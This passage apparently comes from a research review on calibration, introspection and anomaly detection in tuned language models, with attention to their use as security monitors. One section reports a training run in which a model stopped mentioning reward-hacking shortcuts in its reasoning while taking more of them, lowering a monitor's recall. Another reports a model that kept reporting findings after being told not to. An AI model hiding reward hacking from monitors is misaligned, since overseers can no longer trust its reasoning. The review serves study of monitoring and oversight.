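The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals p, so the model scores highest when its confidence is accurate. The first term grows with p, so the model can't score higher by giving wrong answers on purpose and stating low confidence in them.

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with RLCR and several alternatives. They tested the resulting models on eight maths benchmarks and eight others, mostly factual and reading questions.

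| Training | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for correctness only | 64.2% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Rewarding correctness alone changed little. RLCR improved both calibration and ranking, on maths, the training domain, and on the other questions. Wang and colleagues also report that AUROC did not rise during RLCR training, which is hard to reconcile with their final scores.

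They think RLCR could do better if models started with a wider range of stated confidence. In three off-the-shelf models, fewer than 5% of answers came with a confidence below 0.5, even though many were wrong. A model that almost never states 30% confidence learns very slowly to do so, just as a model trained with GRPO learns slowly to give a correct answer it rarely produces. After RLCR, accuracy was 39% lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 10% lower.

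Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each answer is the average of the question's success rate and that answer's correctness (1 or 0). If the model solves a question 30% of the time, right answers get a target of 0.65 and wrong ones 0.15. The training set contains equal numbers of answers at each target value, so low targets are no longer rare.

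On the non-maths questions, CalibSFT alone improved calibration but worsened ranking, cutting ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 while AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The model had learned to be less confident overall, but on this unfamiliar material it was worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Following CalibSFT with RLCR raised AUROC to 0.71.

RLCR may reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ordinary GRPO on two models and two tasks, and it was less accurate in all four comparisons, by 4 to 9 percentage points. Its ECE was lower in all four, but its score on the strict ranking measure differed from GRPO's by less than 0.03 in either direction. Wang and colleagues found no loss of accuracy. The two groups trained on different tasks, which may explain the disagreement, so a developer would have to test for a loss on their own task.

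### Results that don't fit the pattern

A base model's scores do not always separate a tuned model's right answers from its wrong ones. Zollo and colleagues repeated the base-model scoring with five Qwen3 reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. When the base model scored the whole response, average AUROC for the five models ranged from 0.34 to 0.43. This is below the chance level of 0.5, so wrong responses tended to score higher than right ones. When it scored only the final answer, the averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.51.

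Their explanation is that long reasoning chains are unlike the text the base model learned from, so its probabilities no longer reflect whether the answer is correct. *BaseCal* tested short factual answers, mostly from older models. Its results probably don't extend to the reasoning models now used for much of the work in security and research.

Reasoning complicates calibration in another way, because the value of a confidence score depends on when someone reads it. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter model in three ways on the same maths problems and measured confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were.

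Before any reasoning, the original model's confidence predicted which problems it would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.59. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 0.32. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the scores are still informative but reversed, with higher confidence on the problems the model tends to fail. Flipping the scores would give an AUROC of 0.68, which is better than the original model's, but someone who didn't know about the reversal would send the wrong cases for review.

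The same model's confidence was useful once it had finished reasoning. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions per problem and chose the answer by a vote among the 10% with the highest confidence. Accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8% for the model trained with reinforcement learning, but fell by about 5 points for the models trained by supervised fine-tuning and by distillation. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because two of the four benchmarks are competitions with only a few dozen problems.

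One experiment did not clearly show that training a model to agree with users worsens its calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for endorsing planted wrong answers, with a bonus for confident language. On 1,000 ordinary MMLU questions, the model's expected calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that would often arise by chance (p = 0.38). The comparison with a neutrally fine-tuned model was also inconclusive (p = 0.41).

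This result is weak evidence that sycophancy is harmless. The training was short, and in a small check beforehand the model corrected the planted error in two out of three prompts. Sahoo also measured token probabilities on questions with no planted answer, where a tendency to agree with the user would rarely show. But the study does show that rewarding overconfident agreement doesn't necessarily worsen calibration elsewhere.

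### Confidence scores in a monitor

None of these studies tested whether models detect rare events. They measured whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones on trivia, maths, science and tool use, which is a different task from separating attacks from harmless events. A model summarising a log can be justifiably confident that every sentence in its summary is true and still omit the only important line.

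The two tasks are more similar when the model must judge each item. If it calls a login harmless with 97% confidence, that implies a 3% chance of an attack, and a monitor can rank logins by that probability. Overconfidence does little harm if it leaves the ranking unchanged, because the team can lower the threshold for flagging a login.

Saturation is much worse. Suppose a model closes 10,000 alerts as harmless, but ten are attacks, and a team has time to recheck 200. If the model tends to be less confident about the attacks, with an AUROC of 0.8, and the scores follow the bell curves of the earlier examples, rechecking the 200 least confident closures catches about two of the ten. If every closure has a confidence of 1.0, the team can only choose at random and would catch, on average, one attack in every five batches.

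The way a model expresses confidence can also create ties. When Wang and colleagues trained RLCR to state low, medium or high instead of a probability, AUROC on maths was 0.74 rather than 0.82. Token probabilities seldom tie exactly, so a team with access to them may still be able to separate cases that share a stated confidence. With only the stated scores, if a monitor gives every alert the same value, as one triage model does with 0.9, any threshold flags either all the alerts or none.

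## What tuned models register internally and what they report

A triage model that states the same confidence for every alert may still distinguish attacks from other alerts in its activations, the internal numbers that each layer passes to the next. To compare what a model registers with what it reports, researchers need an anomaly they can switch on and off inside the model.

### Injecting a concept

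In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) created such anomalies by adding the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations. He told the model that this might happen and asked whether it detected an injected thought. With the injection at the best layer and strength, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, often before they had written anything they could have inferred it from.

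*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how this works in open models, mainly the tuned version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. The procedure is as follows:

1. The researchers record the model's activations on a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for 100 unrelated words. The difference is the concept vector for bread.
2. They tell the model that they will inject a thought on half of the trials.
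3. On those trials, they multiply the vector by a strength, usually 4, and add it to the activations at layer 37 of 62.
4. They ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about. Another language model judges the answer.

Across 500 concepts, the tuned model's hit rate averaged 38%, with no false alarms. It always detected garlic and never detected irony. In one irony trial, the model denied detecting anything but compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke, so the irony vector apparently influenced the answer without the model reporting it.

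### Evidence carriers and gates

The researchers traced detection to two groups of features, which are patterns of activity that they can measure and alter separately.

Evidence carriers are most common just after the injection layer. Each becomes more active as the injection gets stronger in a particular direction. One, for example, responds to geological terms and helps detect granite. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each contributes very little.

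Gates are in later layers and push the model towards answering "No". They are most active when there is no injection. Evidence carriers suppress them, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

When the researchers reset the gates to their usual level during an injection, the hit rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. But when they started the model's answer with a claim of detection, it still named the right concept 46.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% before the reset. The model still had most of the information about the concept but rarely reported it. Copying gate activity from injection trials into ordinary trials made the model falsely claim detection up to 25.1% of the time.

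The gates look a bit like a criterion, since they hold back a "Yes" until there is enough evidence, but they also seem to be part of the detector. The base model of Gemma 3 reported detecting something in about 40% of trials whether or not there was an injection, so its answers had no sensitivity. Its strongest gate also responded much more weakly to injections than the tuned model's did. Post-training therefore seems to have created part of the detector as well as a tendency to answer "No".

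### Which stage of training matters

The researchers tested saved versions of Olmo 3.1 32B to find which training stage was responsible. The hit rate minus the false alarm rate was −11.5 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and +9.8 after DPO.

A model with no sensitivity has equal hit and false-alarm rates at any criterion, so changing the criterion alone cannot make the difference between them positive, though it can change the size of a difference that is already positive. The negative value means that the fine-tuned model claimed detection more often without an injection than with one. One likely reason is that strong injections can garble a model's answers, and the judge counted garbled answers as "No".

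The researchers then retrained the fine-tuned version of Olmo in several ways, using the same 5,000 pairs of answers:

| Training | Hits minus false alarms (points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 |
| A different contrastive loss, with a KL penalty | +14.3 |
| DPO with the preferred answer chosen at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
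| The same, with a KL penalty | −15.6 |

The successful versions all have a consistent contrast between better and worse answers, which DPO's loss provides by comparing the two directly. Randomizing the preferences removed the benefit, even though the texts and the loss stayed the same. Exposure to good text doesn't explain the benefit, because imitating the preferred answers didn't help. The KL penalty doesn't explain it either, because adding it to supervised fine-tuning didn't help and DPO worked without a reference model.

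The subject of the answers mattered less. Leaving out any one of eight subject areas, such as safety or code, still gave a difference of +8.3 to +14.2.

The benefit depends on the settings. With a β of 0.5 instead of 0.1, DPO left Olmo at −0.3. On the base version of Gemma 3, the best of three short DPO runs reached only +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's own tuned model, so Google's post-training must contribute something else. The researchers don't know why contrastive training has this effect, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that preference tuning always lowers sensitivity. The method narrows a model's range of answers, but it can also teach the model to make a distinction that its earlier versions could not.

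### Refusal and the criterion

Tuning also made the model less likely to report what it had detected. A refusal direction is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and removing it makes the model much less likely to refuse. When the researchers removed this direction from the tuned Gemma 3, its hit rate at an injection strength of 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. They used this strength because the altered model became incoherent at higher ones.

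More hits and more false alarms are what a lower criterion produces. Whether sensitivity changed as well is hard to say. The formulas from the first section give a d' of about 1.8 after the change, but d' is infinite if the false-alarm rate is exactly zero. If the true rate beforehand was 0.12%, d' was already 1.8, and the whole change was in the criterion. If it was 1%, d' rose from 1.1 to 1.8. If it was lower than 0.12%, d' fell. (All of this assumes equal spreads, which language models often don't have.)

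The unaltered model had usable evidence of many injections that it denied. Removing a random direction of the same size mostly didn't improve detection, so the gain from removing the refusal direction isn't a general result of disturbing the model. Removing the refusal direction also improved detection in four other models, though at a strength of 2 the average gain for Olmo was negligible.

The researchers suspect that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts. To test this, they used DPO to train models on about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer affirmed some functional counterpart to human feelings. At strength 2, this improved detection in all five models, with false alarms still near zero. Training for an emotional style of writing also led models to claim detection more often, but false alarms rose sharply. Lindsey had similarly found that, for some older Claude models,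 variants trained to avoid refusals did better than the public versions.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence that the model has information it doesn't use in its answers. The researchers trained a single vector that they added to Gemma's activations on every trial, with or without an injection. It raised the hit rate by 74.7 points on 100 concepts left out of its training, and there were still no false alarms. Since the added vector was always the same, it couldn't indicate whether there had been an injection. That information must have come from the rest of the model, and the vector helped the model use it in its answers.

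### Artificial and natural anomalies

Injecting a concept disturbs the model in a way that never occurs in normal use. An attack in a log, by contrast, reaches the model as text, and if the text looks ordinary, the model may process it without any unusual internal state. Lindsey warns that it is unclear how the injection results apply to more natural conditions.

The question also gives the model a lot of help, since it describes the anomaly and says that half of the trials contain one. When *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested two models without the explanation, asking only whether they noticed anything unusual, hits fell and false alarms rose in both. Someone who reads a model's routine summary hasn't asked it about anomalies at all.

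Whether a model has thoughts is also an unusual subject, so a model may have learned to deny having them without becoming less willing to mention a suspicious login.

In another experiment, which is closer to a natural anomaly, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model normally replied that the word was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the vector for "bread" before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intended. So the model seems to check its past output against its earlier activations. In Opus 4 and 4.1, injections affected this behaviour most at an earlier layer than the one where the model best detected injected thoughts, which suggests a separate mechanism. A model that is good at one kind of self-monitoring may therefore be poor at another.

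The injection experiments show that tuning can create a new ability to detect something and can also suppress reports of it. They don't measure how often either happens with natural inputs. Measuring that requires comparing base and tuned models directly on those inputs.

### Harmful prompts in very small models

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compares how well harmful prompts stand out in a model's activations before and after tuning. Using 200 safe prompts and no harmful ones, the method finds the direction in which the model's activations vary most. It then measures the angle between that direction and a new prompt's activations. The further this angle is from the average for safe prompts, above or below, the more anomalous the prompt.

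The test used 520 harmful prompts and 520 new safe ones. The models had 0.8 and 0.5 billion parameters, and the last column is for tuned models without their refusal direction:

| Model | Base AUROC | Tuned AUROC | Refusal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.964 | 0.950 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.959 | 0.942 | 0.937 |

Tuning lowered AUROC by 0.015 in one family and 0.017 in the other. With this many prompts, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.007, so the loss may be real but is small. Removing refusal changed AUROC even less. A tuned model that has lost most of its ability to refuse a harmful request still has activations that set the request apart, which an outside detector could use.

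It's less certain that the method detects harm. The harmful and safe prompts come from different datasets, so it may partly be detecting differences in writing style. In all six models, it also perfectly separated the harmful prompts from a third dataset of harmless prompts with aggressive wording, which is suspiciously good for such a simple measure. Style could explain the small gap between base and tuned models too, if tuning changes how they represent it. Llorente-Saguer used the test prompts to choose which layer to report, and AUROC varied by up to 0.08 between layers, several times the effect of tuning.

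### Rare words

A natural input can be unusual in its wording alone. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, tested whether rare words make language models worse at recognising grammatical sentences. They generated pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". The pairs cover 67 types of contrast, with 1,000 pairs per type at each of three levels of word frequency. A typical content word occurs about once in 90,000 words of English in the common set and about once in 14 million in the rarest.

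A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. This comparison measures discrimination without depending on a threshold, much as AUROC does.

When sentences used the rarest words instead of the most common ones, the average log probability per word fell by 2.58, which makes each word about 13 times less likely. Yet accuracy in seven base models fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Both sentences in a pair became much less likely, but the models usually still gave the correct one the higher probability.

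Some losses were much larger than the average. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because one can readjust something but can't normally flounce it. Accuracy fell by 14 points on one set of passives that require a model to know this kind of difference. Contrasts marked by a visible ending, such as singular and plural, held up well, and some became easier.

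Some of the harder items are hard for people too. On the types of contrast chosen because models' performance had declined, three native speakers picked the intended sentence in 97.7% of their decisions with common words and 87.7% with the rarest. With the rarest words, they were also twice as likely to leave an item undecided. Keeping only the pairs that at least two of the speakers got right reduced the models' drop from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so ambiguous sentences explain only part of the drop.

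White and Arase also compared three base models with their tuned versions. They compared the probabilities each model gave the sentences, and they also asked it separately whether each sentence was grammatical and checked which sentence got the higher probability of "Yes". The table gives accuracy averaged over the three frequency levels and, for the yes-or-no questions, the change in accuracy from the common words to the rarest.

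| Model | Version | Sentence probability | Asked yes or no | Change with rarest words, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Base | 77.4% | 81.1% | −1.6 |
| | Tuned | 58.9% | 88.3% | −1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Base | 75.3% | 82.7% | −4.5 |
| | Tuned | 76.4% | 85.1% | −4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Base | 76.6% | 85.9% | −1.6 |
| | Tuned | 75.2% | 87.2% | −1.2 |

White and Arase found that tuning made Gemma much worse at grammar when they measured it by sentence probabilities, but the tuned Gemma was the most accurate model of all when they asked the models directly about grammar. They suggest that the probability a tuned model gives a sentence on its own partly reflects what the model has learned about conversations. They also write that tuning consistently lowered accuracy as measured by sentence probability, but in their own results Llama's accuracy rose slightly.

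When asked directly, none of the tuned models lost more accuracy on rare words than its base version did. This is good evidence against a general loss of sensitivity to unusual input, at least for grammar. It is also a reason for caution about detectors that use a tuned model's raw probabilities to find anomalies, since they may flag unfamiliar vocabulary and may miss distinctions the model can make when asked.

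### Knowledge of how common things are

Recognising that something is unusual can also depend on knowing base rates. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested models' knowledge of base rates with questions from ten sets of US population statistics, such as how diabetes varies with age and income. A score of 100 means a model's probabilities are statistically indistinguishable from the real ones, and 0 means they are no better than a crude guess.

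A comparison of base and tuned versions of models from five families used 94 questions that combine two to five personal characteristics. Each tuned model did at least as well overall as its base version. Tuning raised some individual scores from zero and, less often, made a score worse, mainly in the DeepSeek and Gemma families.

All the models scored poorly, which limits what the comparison can show. When asked to choose between possible answers, even the best tuned model averaged 17 out of 100 on these questions. Scores can't go below zero, so if a base model already scores zero on a question, any further damage from tuning won't show.

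The scoring also measures knowledge of rare outcomes only coarsely. If 2% of people in every group have used a certain drug, a model earns points only for estimates between 0% and 4%. A model that estimates 0% and one that estimates 5% both score zero. So these results are evidence against a broad loss of statistical knowledge after tuning, but they can't show whether tuned models have started to neglect rare outcomes.

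### Pressure on written reasoning

Training can also change what a model reports about its own conduct. Google found that in one training run that put pressure directly on a model's written reasoning, the model became less likely to mention reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without properly doing it.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

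Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, the model discussed 89 and did not discuss 11. By the end there would be 126. The model would discuss 80 of them, only about a tenth fewer than before, and would not discuss 46, about four times as many as before.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure is probably why the model stopped mentioning them. The published figures don't include the model's activations, so it is unclear whether the model still represented the unmentioned shortcuts as shortcuts.

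Someone tracking only the vocabulary of the model's reasoning would have seen a 61% improvement while its behaviour got worse. Even for a monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned, recall would have fallen from 89% to 64%.

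## Narrow task instructions and unrequested findings

A model can also leave out a finding because nobody asked about it, and people do something similar. In an experiment described in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 24 experienced radiologists searched chest CT scans for lung nodules, and the last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty didn't report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, in which people busy with one task miss something unrelated in plain view. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five such studies in radiology. In some, the unexpected object was a real medical finding, such as a large breast mass.

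### Hazards outside the request

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, looked for the same pattern in AI. The main test used 64 short written radiology cases, each combining one of eight lung nodules with one of eight dangerous findings, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with pressure building up in the chest). Four models received every case with three different instructions:

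- The focused instruction asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.
- The strict instruction told the model to report only the nodule and mention nothing else.
- The open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings.

With the open instruction, all four models reported the dangerous finding almost every time. With the focused instruction, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. No model reported it with the strict instruction.

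The figures from the focused test are probably somewhat too low. Two of the tested models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also judged whether each answer mentioned the finding. They read only the first 1,500 characters of the answer, so they would have missed a warning at the end of a long work-up. When Shin repeated the test three weeks later and had the judges read whole answers, the two GPT models reported the finding in only 19–20% of cases.

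Shin gives each model the same cases with focused and open instructions, and counts an omission under the focused instruction only if the model reported that finding in the same case when asked openly. If the cases had differed, the focused ones might have contained subtler findings. The rule also excludes omissions that the instruction didn't cause, since a model that can't recognise free air under the diaphragm would omit it under either instruction.

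### Obedience or blindness

A model that omits a pneumothorax after being told to mention only the nodule is following its instructions, so the strict condition shows little beyond instruction-following. The focused request is more informative because it leaves the model free to mention other findings. A doctor who asks for a nodule work-up would still want to know about a life-threatening finding on the same scan.

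Shin argues that even with people, whose omissions also begin with an instruction, it is hard to tell whether they left out a finding because they followed the instruction or because they didn't notice it. In one study that Shin cites, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had a melanoma. But a person may not see the sign at all, whereas a model could detect the finding and still write only about the nodule. The open condition shows that the model can report the finding, but not whether it detected the finding while writing the work-up. Asking the model afterwards wouldn't settle this, because it could reread the case before answering. Researchers would have to look at its internal states during the original task.

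One of Shin's experiments suggests that whether a model reports an unrequested finding depends more on the breadth of its answer than on how much work it has to do. Shin asked one, two or three questions about the nodule in 24 of the cases. Haiku reported the dangerous finding in none of the cases when asked one question and in 88% when asked three, as its answers grew longer. If extra questions used up a limited supply of attention, Haiku should have reported the finding less often. The GPT models never reported it, however many questions they were asked. A short, narrow answer probably has no place for an unrequested finding, though some models leave it out of longer answers too.

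How striking the hazard is may also matter. In 36 written driving scenes with hazards such as a child entering the road, the four models mentioned the hazard 58–97% of the time when asked only about the vehicle ahead.

### The image test

Shin also adapted the gorilla experiment. Shin gave the four models chest images with a small yellow star or a translucent disc added, and asked them either to count pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw, "including anything unexpected or artificial". The table shows the share of answers that reported the star. The last column shows the share that wrongly reported an artificial object in 11 images without one.

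| Model | Star, counting ribs | Star, open description | No object, open description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.00 |

With the open instruction, d' ranged from 1.4 to 2.3, so the models could detect the objects better than chance. But that instruction is almost a question about the object, which probably lowers the models' criterion for reporting one. GPT-4o's false alarms on 4 of the 11 clean images are consistent with a lower criterion.

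It is unclear whether counting ribs also lowered sensitivity. No model raised a false alarm while counting, but zero out of 11 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 24%, a range too wide for a useful estimate of d'. Two of the images were duplicates and two weren't X-rays, but excluding them didn't reverse any of the comparisons.

### Differences between models

Shin ran 24 of the written cases on three larger models in June 2026. GPT-5 never reported the dangerous finding with either narrow instruction, but many of its answers were empty. That left only 9 cases to compare with the focused instruction and 21 with the strict one. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the finding in 0–9% of cases.

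Claude Opus 4.8 reported the unrequested finding in 83–96% of cases. In one answer, it mentioned "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". Shin then told the model that any mention of other findings would count as a failure, and it still reported them in 96% of cases.

So training a model to follow instructions doesn't inevitably cause the gap. The gap also didn't shrink steadily as models became more capable, since GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o mini.

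### A second reader

As a remedy, Shin also tried having a second model check the first model's reports. GPT-4o mini wrote a nodule report for each of the 24 cases and left out the dangerous finding every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report and the original case, with instructions to flag any critical finding the report omitted, and caught all 24 omissions.

On 24 similar cases with no dangerous finding, the second reader raised three false alerts. None was for an acute condition. One was an objection to the follow-up recommended for the nodule, and two were about reassuring details that the report left out.

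Even so, alerts like these would outnumber real ones in practice. If 10 reports in 1,000 omitted a critical finding, a reader with these rates would flag all 10 and about 124 others. The perfect recall is also less surprising because the second reader was answering an open question about a short text, which Sonnet had already done well in the main test. The result shows that a second, open question can recover what a narrow request left out, but it is weaker evidence about omissions that are hard to spot.

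### Does tuning cause the gap?

All seven models in Shin's study had been through post-training, and the study has no versions from before that training to compare them with. Shin suggests that developers differ in how they weigh following instructions against reporting dangers. This would explain the contrast between Opus and GPT-5, but only someone with access to the training could test it. Comparing models from before and after post-training would be difficult anyway, because a base model may not follow any of the three instructions reliably.

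The closest evidence comes from studies of flawed or unanswerable requests, where the right response is to point out the problem. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that handle both images and text on requests that referred to missing objects, contradicted themselves or couldn't be carried out. The models often proceeded without mentioning the flaw, but they could find such problems when the prompt explicitly asked about them. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models suppress what they could say in order to comply with the user. As in Shin's study, asking about problems changes the task, so the result doesn't prove that the models had noticed the flaw the first time.

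*AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer questions that have no definite answer. It compared stages of training by following Tülu 3 from its Llama 3.1 base model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. For questions that leave out necessary information, recall (the share the model declined to answer) fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then made abstention worse again. A fall in recall alone doesn't show that sensitivity fell.

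Other training has had the opposite effect. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), DPO made Qwen2.5-VL-7B more likely to decline when an image didn't contain enough evidence for an answer, by 54 percentage points in one setting and 28 in another. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning that rewards a model for declining unanswerable questions and explaining what is missing. Its 3-billion-parameter model improved at both and also got more answerable questions right, though it made a few more needless refusals. The direction of the effect therefore seems to depend more on what the training rewards than on the type of training.

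A model can also recognise a problem without acting on it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that reasoning models may recognise that a question lacks essential information and still give a definite answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning made them better at detecting the missing information and made them abstain more often, but they still abstained less often than they detected the problem.

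None of these studies involves a hazard that the user hasn't asked about, so whether tuning widens Shin's gap remains untested. Their results show that tuning could either widen or narrow it.

### Rare tool failures

Mao's study of tool failures, mentioned in the first section, tested whether a model that sees thousands of normal results still reacts to an abnormal one. Three small models repeatedly called the same software tool, which returned an invalid result, such as a wrong checksum, at one of eight rates between 20% and 0.01%. Mao recorded how many words the models used to explain each failure and how confident they said they were.

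The way of asking for an explanation mattered more than the failure rate:

- When the models had to explain each failure immediately, explanations peaked at 28 words at a failure rate of 5% and levelled off at 17–19 words at the three rarest rates.
- When they explained a whole batch of calls at the end, they wrote 32–43 words at every rate.
- When nobody asked, they wrote almost nothing about the failure.

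The other two methods, which asked after a delay or mentioned the preceding run of successes, mostly produced shorter explanations than the batch method.

Mao had predicted that explanations would get longer as failures became surprising, then much shorter once failures were too rare to stand out. The average length of immediate explanations rose and then partly fell, but individual answers varied so much that this curve was not statistically distinguishable from a straight line (p = 0.81).

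The failures that Mao forced at the three rarest rates also came after a block of prewritten successful calls and a note describing a long run of successes. Any difference between rare and common failures could therefore come from this change in method.

Word count is a poor measure of noticing because a model can describe a failure at length without recognizing that anything is wrong. In one condition, the models had to explain the result immediately, without being told that the call had failed. Qwen3-8B described the checksum discrepancy but concluded that nothing unusual had happened in two of three runs. Llama 3.1 8B called the same kind of failure unusual in two of three runs, and Mistral 7B hedged in all three. When Mao told the models that a failure had occurred, all of them called it unusual every time.

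The samples are tiny, and the instructions forbade the models to recalculate the checksum, which removed one way of confirming the problem. But the labels are a closer measure of noticing than the word counts are. Stated confidence doesn't make up for what these measures miss, because the models weren't predicting anything that could turn out right or wrong.

### Missing content

An anomaly can be something missing, such as a deleted line in a log. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked which were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged an F1 score of 71%. No model scored above 40% on code changes.

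Three of the models also had to find lines that Fu and colleagues had inserted, and they scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code. Fu and colleagues suspect that the architecture explains the difference, because a language model works by attending to parts of its input and a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. Putting a "missing line" marker in each gap raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 67% to 83%. This supports their explanation, although the markers also make the task easier by showing where lines are missing.

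Scores were lower when fewer lines were missing, which is a bad sign for detecting rare omissions. Part of the drop may be arithmetic, because the same number of false alarms lowers precision more when there are fewer real omissions to find.

The project website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still lists only the original 14 models, but *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reran the benchmark and got better results on two of the three kinds of document. F1 was about 99% on poems and 100% on number sequences. The researchers got these scores after adding checks on the output and rerunning faulty parts. Even so, the results make it unlikely that attention inherently prevents models from noticing simple deletions.

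Code changes remained difficult because the model now reported far too many omissions instead of overlooking them. With one prompt, it found 99.9% of the missing lines, but only 29% of the lines it listed were really missing. With a more general prompt, it found 93% of the missing lines, and only 13% of those it listed were really missing.

Comparing two versions line by line is easier than judging whether a report covers everything important. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), language models checked clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Each flawed note contained one error and was paired with a correct version. Eight versions of the judge rated the flawed note below the correct one 79–94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50–63% of the time when it was an omission (chance is 50%).

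Telling the judge to check for completeness mainly made it flag more notes, including correct ones. With the simplest version, it flagged 40% of notes with omissions, up from 10%, and 32% of correct notes, up from 9%. AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.54, so the change was mostly in the judge's threshold for flagging, not in its ability to distinguish the two kinds of notes.

Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one helped. A single prompt that did this caught 37% of the notes with omissions, with 6% false alarms. Shin's second reader had a perfect score, but it only had to find one alarming item in a brief case. In a consultation with dozens of facts, a second reader would probably miss many omissions unless it checked the facts one by one.

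## Attack detection and alert triage

In security triage, the user asks directly whether an alert is an attack, so a miss can't be explained by the request being too narrow. The task is still a demanding test because attacks are rare, attackers keep changing their methods, and analysts have time for only a few alerts a day.

In Canale's simulated company, the simplest detector compares each logged event with a list of known attack patterns. It caught 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, it caught 1%.

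### Base rates and new kinds of attack

Axelsson described the base-rate problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, and that an acceptable rate might sometimes be too low to achieve.

Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (2012) apply the argument to a company whose systems write a million audit records a day and whose alarms are handled by one security officer. One or two intrusions happen each day and each leaves about ten records, so on a day with two intrusions, about 20 records in the million come from an attack. A detector that flagged all 20 and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. For two alarms in three to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to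 be 1 in 100,000.

Language models usually review alerts that programs cheaper to run have already picked out. In Canale's simulation, about 420,000 events a day produce 85 alerts for the model, so attacks are much more common among those alerts than in the raw logs.

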